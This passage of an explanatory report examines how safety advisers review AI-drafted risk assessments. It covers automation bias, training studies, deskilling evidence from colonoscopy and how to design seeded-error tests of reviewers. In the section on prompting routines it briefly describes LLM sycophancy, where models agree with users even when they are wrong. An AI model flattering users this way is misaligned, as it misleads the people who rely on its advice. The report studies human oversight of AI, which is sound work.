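Some differences between the experiments and safety work suggest that advisers would catch more errors than the participants did, while others suggest they would catch fewer. The online workers reading emissions tables had no training in the subject and little at stake. An experienced adviser should do better, and she can also visit the site, talk to the crew and measure the air. But more than half of the scored values in the emissions experiment were wrong, and every score the teachers saw was wrong. Serious faults may be much rarer in real drafts, which makes it easier to stop looking for them. The participants also worked for only one short session, so the experiments couldn't measure how an adviser's attention changes after a year of mostly good drafts.

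If an adviser checks fifty assessments a week, 5% of them contain one serious fault, and she catches 80% of the faults, she still approves a dangerous assessment about once every two weeks. Nobody knows whether 80% is realistic, and her detection rate could fall as she gets used to drafts that are nearly always sound.

Stein's paper, which he presented at a conference on nuclear risk in July 2026, is the closest in subject to safety work. It covers AI-assisted review of probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely accidents are at a nuclear plant. Stein calls his contribution "anticipatory" because such use is still limited. He took no measurements, and his predictions draw on aviation, medicine and defence, so they aren't separate evidence that nuclear reviewers miss errors.

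He expects slow reviews to have some protection because reviewers have months, several people examine the same material, and they have to justify their conclusions in writing. But he also expects reviewers to get used to reliable output and start treating the lack of an AI warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Each person may also assume that somebody else has checked. A safety adviser who approves the tank assessment alone on a busy afternoon faces the same risks without the extra time or reviewers.

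Stein also cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer commission and omission errors. Merely having to follow a procedure didn't give the same protection, which may explain why a signature box does little by itself. An adviser who has to explain to the crew why the tank is safe to enter may check more carefully than one who signs to complete a workflow.

Asking practitioners how well they check AI output is unlikely to show how many errors they catch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the AI research nonprofit METR in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer to finish their work but believed they had been 20% faster. The study measured speed rather than missed errors, but it shows that skilled people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work.

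For safety practitioners, the most important missing figure is the share of an AI draft's omitted hazards that they notice, compared with the share they would find by assessing the same job unaided. Researchers would also need to compare specialists with general advisers on the same drafts, vary the number of drafts each person checks, and record both the correct hazards reviewers delete and the wrong ones they accept.

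## Whether training prevents over-reliance

Some kinds of training make people accept fewer wrong suggestions from an automated tool. None has eliminated over-reliance in an experiment, and the benefit can be limited to the kind of error people practised on. The experiments used students, doctors and online volunteers instead of safety practitioners, so employers have to judge how far the results apply to hazard lists and legal registers.

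The table describes five kinds of training, which a real course might combine.

| Kind of training | What the trainee does | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about automation bias | Learns that people tend to follow automated advice and miss what it leaves out | She notices this tendency in herself and checks more |
| Meeting the tool's failures | Practises with a tool that sometimes fails | She stops expecting the tool to be right |
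| General AI literacy | Takes a course on how LLMs work, how to prompt them and where they go wrong | She knows when to doubt the output |
| Prompting or checking routine | Follows fixed steps whenever she uses the tool | She keeps thinking for herself when she is busy |
| Practice with feedback | Looks for planted errors and then sees the answers | She learns how often the tool is wrong and which errors she misses |

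### Telling people about automation bias

The simplest training is a warning. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. They had to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, respond when they passed points on a map, and press a button when a gauge went into the red. A computer aid announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, and it gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

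The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also had to check every instruction, but the researchers explained the two kinds of error to them and how to prevent each. On average, the groups followed this many of the six wrong instructions:

- Could check: 3.84
- Must check: 3.31
- Must check, with an explanation of the errors: 2.59

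The explanation helped, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. An order to check had no significant effect without the explanation. Neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

None of the training significantly changed omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, although the third group had learned to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. In another of Skitka's experiments, people with the aid missed 2.44 of six unannounced events, while people without it missed 0.18. Both groups could see the gauges, so having the aid seems to have made people look at them less.

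A lecture on automation bias might therefore lead an adviser reviewing the draft about the tank to check whether a dust mask stops vapour, but it probably wouldn't help her notice that the draft doesn't mention the risk of low oxygen.

### Letting trainees meet the tool's failures

People can know that a tool sometimes fails and still not expect it to fail while they are using it. Researchers in Berlin therefore let trainees experience such failures in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. Users could check its work against readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

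*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes two experiments of this kind. In the earlier one (Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, 2006), the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might fail. But when the aid reported no faults, they didn't look for faults any more often than the others did.

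The later experiment tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid raised no alarm for a fault. About half of the 23 engineering students trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly, although they too had been warned that it could fail. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults.

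| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The groups were very small, but the difference on the first fault was statistically significant. On the second fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, presumably because the first fault had taught them the same lesson. Learning from a missed fault is harmless in a simulation, but an adviser shouldn't have to learn it from a real accident in a tank.

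The training didn't help against wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover failures in every function of the aid. For people who review AI drafts, that means practising finding missing hazards as well as wrong controls. An adviser who has only practised finding invented regulations may be no better than an untrained one at noticing that a hazard list leaves out oxygen.

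In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulation in 2010. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. They then worked with the aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of this half followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

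Eleven people followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A record of which sources a reviewer opened is therefore weak evidence that she checked the AI's output. She should also write down what each source says, because that is harder to do without reading the source.

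Manzey also co-wrote the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since even the best-trained groups made some errors. Training can still reduce the number of errors, but an employer shouldn't rely on a trained reviewer's sign-off as the only protection for workers entering a tank.

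### General AI literacy courses

Doctors who had completed a long, broad course in AI literacy still did worse when an LLM gave them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

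NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
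|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores was 8.3 to 19.7 points. The scores were averaged over six cases, three of which contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the three cases with errors, where it would have been about 23 points.

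The trial doesn't compare trained with untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than from bad advice doing harm. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover, so some doctors may have dropped out. A companion trial with 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only people with AI training, so it can't show whether training helps either.

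In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a similar trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which came from three LLMs of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So training had left room for improvement, and it helped to warn physicians about accuracy as they made each decision.

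A traffic-light rating might well flag the dust mask. But if all three LLMs overlook rust, they will rate the tank assessment green, which will give the adviser another reason to stop checking it.

Evidence about other courses is weaker. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults played the part of an LLM in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at an average of 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. These self-ratings don't show that the participants could find errors.

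*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that after a school workshop, students regulated their use of an LLM better in a science task two days later. The test included whether they noticed that a suggested prompt omitted information about the task. But the researchers assigned students to groups by class timetable at a single school, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start.

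A little knowledge of AI may increase over-reliance. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a health care study in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than novices or experts did. The study compared people with different amounts of knowledge, so it doesn't prove that a short course increases over-reliance. It is still a reason to test reviewers after a course rather than assume they have become safer.

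### Prompting and checking routines

LLMs tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether training could protect people from it. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their importance for survival in an emergency, first alone and then a final time after discussing them with GPT-4o. They did this twice before training and twice after it.

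All participants watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting tips. The other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

The special training did not make the final rankings significantly more accurate than the general tips did. It also did not significantly reduce how many of a person's wrong items reappeared in the AI's advice, although it made the AI much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the person had.

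In the experiment, people who started with worse rankings also got worse advice. Similarly, if an adviser lists the hazards before using the AI and pastes her list into the request, the AI may build on it and repeat its gaps. She can avoid this by withholding her list until the AI has produced its own, then comparing the two. She can still ask the AI to look for gaps in her list afterwards.

A more favourable result comes from *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), in which 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy. They wrote without AI, with ChatGPT but no guidance, and with ChatGPT and a five-step routine:

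1. Think about the question first.
2. Use the AI for specific research.
3. Construct the argument.
4. Review it critically.
5. Reflect on the result.

When participants followed the routine, experts rated their reasoning higher, and participants reported handing less of their thinking to the AI. Using ChatGPT without guidance didn't improve their reasoning.

However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of the order in which people did the tasks. In one place the order varies, while in another everyone writes without AI first, then with unguided AI, and finally with the routine. If the second is right, people used the routine on their third attempt at the same question, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The experiment also included no planted errors for people to find, so it shows at most that a routine can improve reasoning.

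Fixed steps are still useful because they can prompt a reviewer to make checks that the draft itself would never prompt. Telling her to "check the draft carefully" adds little to the general instruction to verify, which failed in Skitka's experiment, but "Write down who measured the oxygen, when and with which instrument" requires an answer that she can't get from the draft alone. Whether such steps help reviewers find more errors remains to be tested.

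### Feedback on what the reviewer missed

People may not learn how good a tool's advice is just by using it. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser over repeated conversations only when the researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had always been wrong remained as persuasive as one that had always been right.

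Safety work rarely provides this kind of feedback. Suppose a draft fails to mention the risk of low oxygen, the adviser approves it, and the crew cleans the tank without harm because somebody had left the hatch open the day before. She may take this as a sign that the draft was sound. After a hundred such jobs, she would still have little idea how often the tool is wrong.

Reviewers also can't rely on their own sense of whether the AI helped. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did. The students in those two groups could therefore tell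 that the AI had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change was for the better.

All the students attended the lecture, so we can't tell from the exercise what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such coursework with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. Their method would suit hazard lists, because a trainer can compare an adviser's two versions and show her what she gained and lost by reading the AI's draft.

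The feedback should explain what kind of error the tool made. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, and other work in which feedback on a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and needless rejection. Telling an adviser that the tool recommended a dust mask because it treated vapour like dust shows her where to be suspicious next time, whereas telling her only that the draft had three faults gives her a general reason for suspicion.

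### The cost of too much distrust

Training that only shows people an AI's failures could teach them to reject everything unfamiliar. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI accepted more bad advice, while people with low trust rejected more good advice. The second link was stronger, with correlations of -0.74 to -0.90. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a course lowered people's trust.

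*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quiz questions, reports that students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in only about 4%. The more often an AI is right, the more chances people have to reject good advice, so the comparison doesn't prove that students were too suspicious in general.

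If every practice draft is full of errors, a safety adviser can score well by rejecting anything she doesn't recognise, including real hazards. Some drafts should be sound, and others should include a real hazard that most advisers wouldn't have thought of, such as vapour from a pipe to a neighbouring tank. The trainer should count deleting that hazard as a serious mistake.

### How long the effects last

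Most of these experiments tested people on the day they trained. The longest gap between training and a test that still showed a benefit was two days, after the school workshop. These results provide little evidence on whether a course taken in January would help a reviewer check a tank assessment in November.

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who saw the aid fail early kept checking almost everything for the rest of a two-hour session. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for people who had seen no failure. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered, but their checking didn't decline. Nobody knows whether checking would stay as high after months of good AI drafts.

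Regular use of AI doesn't replace training. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged misinformation much more accurately while a chatbot helped them. When they worked alone after talking to it, their accuracy declined steadily over the four-week study. Tiredness within each session may partly explain the decline, but being corrected by an AI evidently didn't teach them to find errors on their own.

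### A training sequence for a safety reviewer

An employer can combine these findings into one exercise in which the adviser makes her own assessment, reviews an AI draft, and then returns to her assessment. Some of these steps have more evidence behind them than others, and none of the experiments tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the adviser does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided assessment | Visits the tank or studies a file of photographs, drawings and records, then lists the hazards and controls | Mixed evidence from experiments on judging before seeing AI advice. Its value in training for hazard lists is an inference. |
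| 2. Faulty AI draft | Reviews a draft with planted errors, knowing that it may contain some but not which ones | Good evidence from the Berlin simulations that meeting failures reduces errors of the same kind. That it works for documents is an inference. |
| 3. Comparison | Compares the draft with her own list and the evidence, and records what she accepts, adds and deletes | Inference. Hayden and colleagues show that comparing answers reveals changes, but not that it improves later reviews. |
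| 4. Feedback | Sees every planted error, including those she missed, and every correct item she deleted | Good evidence that people need to know the right answers to adjust their reliance. Its effect on safety reviewers is an inference. |
| 5. Repetition at intervals | Repeats the exercise with new workplaces and errors | Inference. The evidence on how long training lasts is too thin to set an interval. |

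For the tank, the trainer could use an assessment that confined-space specialists have already agreed on. The employer's LLM would write a draft, and the trainer would edit it to produce different versions. One might recommend the dust mask, leave out low oxygen and include an invented gas reading, while another might be correct throughout. The adviser shouldn't know which version she has.

The trainer should record commission and omission errors separately, because the Berlin results suggest that improvement in one may not carry over to the other. Suppose an adviser finds the dust mask and the invented reading but misses the oxygen hazard. If her list from the first step included the hazard, the draft probably distracted her, and she needs more practice at comparing. If her list also left it out, she needs to learn about confined spaces, and further AI training won't help.

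An explanation of automation bias takes a few minutes and fits best just before the adviser gets the faulty draft, which will show her what the bias means in practice. Skitka's results suggest that such an explanation reduces commission errors. The course on how LLMs work can come earlier and be brief, since there is little evidence that a longer one would make her better at finding errors.

The exercise depends on a good answer key, which an LLM shouldn't write alone. If the trainer also overlooks low oxygen, they will tell the adviser that the draft was complete, and the adviser will leave more confident in a list that omits a potentially fatal hazard.

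## How a reviewer's skill can be kept and tested

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety practitioners get worse at identifying hazards when an LLM always writes the first list. The closest evidence is about doctors, and it is mixed.

### Unaided detection after AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

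| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The doctors may have hurried more, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with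 the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before the centres introduced it, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Either the patients had changed, or the AI didn't fully make up for what the doctors had lost.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With only 19 doctors, a few unusual results can change the average. Budzyń and colleagues also caution that rates at centres that started high may simply have returned to normal.

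Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear whether all patients in the second period were randomly assigned. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) note that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

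| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

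The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any deskilling may wear off once people stop using the AI. This would not reassure an employer whose adviser reviews AI drafts every week, because her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. She may also get less practice than they did, because a doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel, while an adviser who reads a finished hazard list may not look for hazards herself at all.

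In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right. The result is a good reason to check whether reviewers can still work unaided, but an employer can't use it to predict how much skill reviewers will lose.

### Experiments with shorter tasks

Several experiments have tested people soon after they used AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, could ask an AI for help with some of the problems, including for the answer itself. When they had to work without the AI, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more readily.

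How people use AI help may affect their skill more than how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill correlated more closely with how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than with how often they had asked for help, though people who reason more may learn faster anyway. The result still gives employers some reason to have advisers write their own hazard lists before they open the AI draft, both to maintain their skill and to improve that day's assessment.

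Shen and Tamkin tested skills closer to reviewing in an experiment with 52 novice programmers. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with access to AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults in it. If the same happened in safety work, a newcomer who learned about tanks from AI drafts would be worse at checking those drafts.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Doing worse at fractions ten minutes after losing access to a chatbot is very different from a reviewer forgetting how to assess a confined space.

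HSE's 2026/27 project on cognitive offloading, ThinkSHARP ("Cognitive Resilience in AI-Augmented Safety Decision Making"), may provide evidence closer to safety work. A search found no published results or description of the method, so employers can't yet use the project to set a training interval or a limit on AI use.

### People who never learned to work unaided

Brandon's worry about "knowledge atrophy" is mainly that people will never acquire the knowledge, which is different from deskilling. When he started, there was no email or online training, and people learned by talking to someone who had done the job. An adviser who starts work today may never have to list the hazards of a tank without a draft in front of her. Comparing her results with last year's would show no decline, because she had no unaided skill to lose. An employer has to compare her results with a fixed standard, such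 as the list that specialists agreed on for the same tank.

Brandon thinks AI can also help pass on experience. He designed his digital twin to write as he does and follow his ethical framework and way of making decisions, and he imagines other professionals leaving a "digital mentor" when they retire. A newcomer could ask it why he would insist on disconnecting a pipe when the valve is already shut.

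This could preserve reasons that rarely appear in a finished risk assessment. But a good human mentor would take the newcomer to the tank and ask what she sees before telling her anything, whereas a chatbot normally answers at once. An employer could set the chatbot to wait until she has entered her own list, but nobody appears to have tested whether that works.

There is a little evidence that AI can help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, and colonoscopy trainees still have to carry out the examination themselves.

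### How to run a seeded-error test

*AI won’t take your job—but it might take your safety skills*, an opinion article in The Safety Mag, argues that few organisations measure whether people can still work safely without AI. It gives no figures. An employer can fairly easily measure both this ability and how well people review AI drafts.

Specialists can prepare the drafts for a seeded-error test as they do for the training exercise, but they need several real jobs to fit in enough faults. The reviewer gets her normal working time, the site file and access to the law and guidance. If she would normally visit the site, she should visit it for the test too.

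The marker should keep three scores, because a single total can hide a dangerous weakness. Here is a made-up result:

| What the drafts contain | What the marker counts | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong statements | She corrects or rejects the statement | 16 found (80%) | 58% to 92% |
| 20 missing hazards | She adds the hazard | 9 found (45%) | 26% to 66% |
| 100 correct items | False alarms, where she deletes or wrongly changes the item | 6 false alarms (6%) | 3% to 12% |

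Her combined score for faults is 25 out of 40, or 63%, which doesn't show that she misses more than half of the omitted hazards. The false alarms matter because someone who rejected every line would find all 20 wrong statements. Writing "check for other hazards" shouldn't count as finding one. If she reports a fault that isn't in the answer key, the specialists should check it before calling it a false alarm, since they may have missed it themselves.

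The reviewer can also record how sure she is of each decision. Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, suggests measuring whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. A reviewer who misses the oxygen hazard might still ask a colleague for help if she has marked the draft as doubtful, but she will probably send the crew in if she is certain the draft is complete.

People check more carefully when they know they are being tested. To see how reviewers work on an ordinary day, an employer could tell them that test drafts will occasionally appear among the real ones, without saying when. Someone must then intercept each test draft before it reaches a crew, whatever the reviewer decides.

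### What a score can prove

A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 faults scores 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. A drop to 14 next year wouldn't by itself show that her skill had declined.

Suppose the employer wants to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer finds at least 90% of faults. She would have to find 29 out of 29. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90% would manage this less than 5% of the time:

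0.9²⁹ = 0.047

With 28 faults the figure is 0.052, which is just too high. If the employer allows one miss, the test needs 46 faults.

Good reviewers will often fail to meet this standard. Someone who finds 95% of faults in the long run has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer finds fewer than 90% of faults.

The author calculated these figures, using the Wilson method for the intervals. They don't come from a published standard for safety reviewers. The calculation treats the faults as independent and equally hard to find, which real faults aren't. An adviser who doesn't understand ventilation may miss four faults for that one reason, and finding 29 obvious mistakes would show only that she can find obvious ones. The intervals are therefore usually too narrow.

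A sensible rule is that a reviewer must find every fault that could kill someone, whatever her total score. If she scores 80% and the four faults she missed were outdated titles in a legal register, that might be acceptable while she improves. If one of them was a lack of oxygen in a tank, she shouldn't approve confined-space assessments until she has had more training and passed a new test.

Even then, a test with three such faults can disqualify a reviewer but can't show that she is reliable. A reviewer who catches such faults only half the time would still find all three in about one test out of eight.

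### Other evidence of competence

A seeded-error test shows how well a reviewer checks drafts, but it doesn't show directly whether she can still identify hazards without a draft. To test that, she needs to assess a job unaided from time to time and compare her list with the specialists' list. The first assessment should be done before the employer introduces the AI, because without a baseline nobody can tell later whether she has got worse. The jobs should be about equally difficult each time, or the employer will have the same problem as the Polish study, where the patients changed along with the technology.

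Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI, and the same comparison is useful here. If an adviser finds 17 of 20 hazards alone and 14 in a similar job with an AI draft, the draft may be making her worse. If she finds 10 alone and 16 with the draft, the AI is helping, but she may not know enough to review that kind of work without support.

Day-to-day records can show how a reviewer reaches her decisions. For each draft, she should keep the AI's version, her own list of hazards and the final assessment, and give a reason for every important change. A note such as "Added low oxygen: walls rusty, hatch shut for six months, no air test" shows what she knew and where she looked, which "Reviewed and amended" does not. A specialist can also use these reasons to check a few of her decisions each month, including decisions to delete hazards.

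Review time is easier to measure than judgement, but the employer needs a realistic figure for how long a review takes. It can use the time reviewers took when they passed the test. If an adviser needed 40 minutes per draft, fifty drafts would take her more than 33 hours, which is most of her working week. If the employer gives her only ten minutes per draft, it can't rely on her test score, because she had four times as long in the test. A long review isn't necessarily careful, but 90 seconds is too short to compare a complicated assessment with a site file.

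The employer should also be able to show that the reviewer has the authority to reject a draft. A written rule helps, but a record of occasions when she rejected one, the job waited and no manager overruled her without dealing with her reasons is better evidence.

Many workplaces seem to lack even basic safeguards against errors in AI-generated safety documents. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports on a survey by Tradesafe, a safety products company. Only 23% of safety professionals said that these documents get an independent review, and only 18% of workers said that their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in them. A vendor's survey is weak evidence of how common these gaps are, and where there is no independent review, the person who requested the draft may still check it.

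### Why the acceptance rate isn't enough

A reviewer's acceptance rate is a poor measure of her skill, though managers may be tempted to use it because software can easily count how many drafts she accepts. Suppose two advisers each review 100 drafts, five of which have a serious fault. If the first rejects only those five and the second rejects only five sound drafts, both have an acceptance rate of 95%, even though the second missed every serious fault.

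A low approval rate is no better than a high one as proof that a reviewer checks carefully, since she may be rejecting good work. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but it could mean that the tool has improved, the jobs have become simpler or she has stopped reading the drafts. The employer has to find out independently which drafts were sound, either by planting faults or by having a specialist reassess a random sample.

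### What a small employer can afford

A full test of 29 faults needs around ten drafts, with about three faults in each. At 40 minutes per draft, the reviewer would spend nearly seven hours on them, and the specialists' time to prepare the drafts would probably cost more than the reviewer's. A firm with one safety adviser also has nobody else to write the answer key, and she can't test herself on faults she planted.

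Small firms could share the work of preparing the test. A trade association could prepare one set of drafts for all its members, or two firms could exchange old assessments and plant faults in them for each other. Shared drafts would test knowledge of the trade better than knowledge of a particular site, so each firm should add a few faults from its own workplace. A firm could also spread the test over a year by giving the reviewer one draft a month with two or three faults in it. The test would reach 29 faults by the end of the year, but the result would be a yearly average and could hide a decline in the reviewer's skill.

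HSE says that employers should manage risk in a "sensible, proportionate, and pragmatic way", and a firm can limit its testing of reviewers accordingly. If a firm cleans its tank once a year, proving that someone can safely review an AI draft of the risk assessment may cost far more than the AI saves. Paying a confined-space specialist to inspect the tank and write the assessment would be cheaper. A shop owner can walk round her stockroom, write down the hazards and then compare them with the AI's list, which takes perhaps twenty minutes and keeps her in practice.
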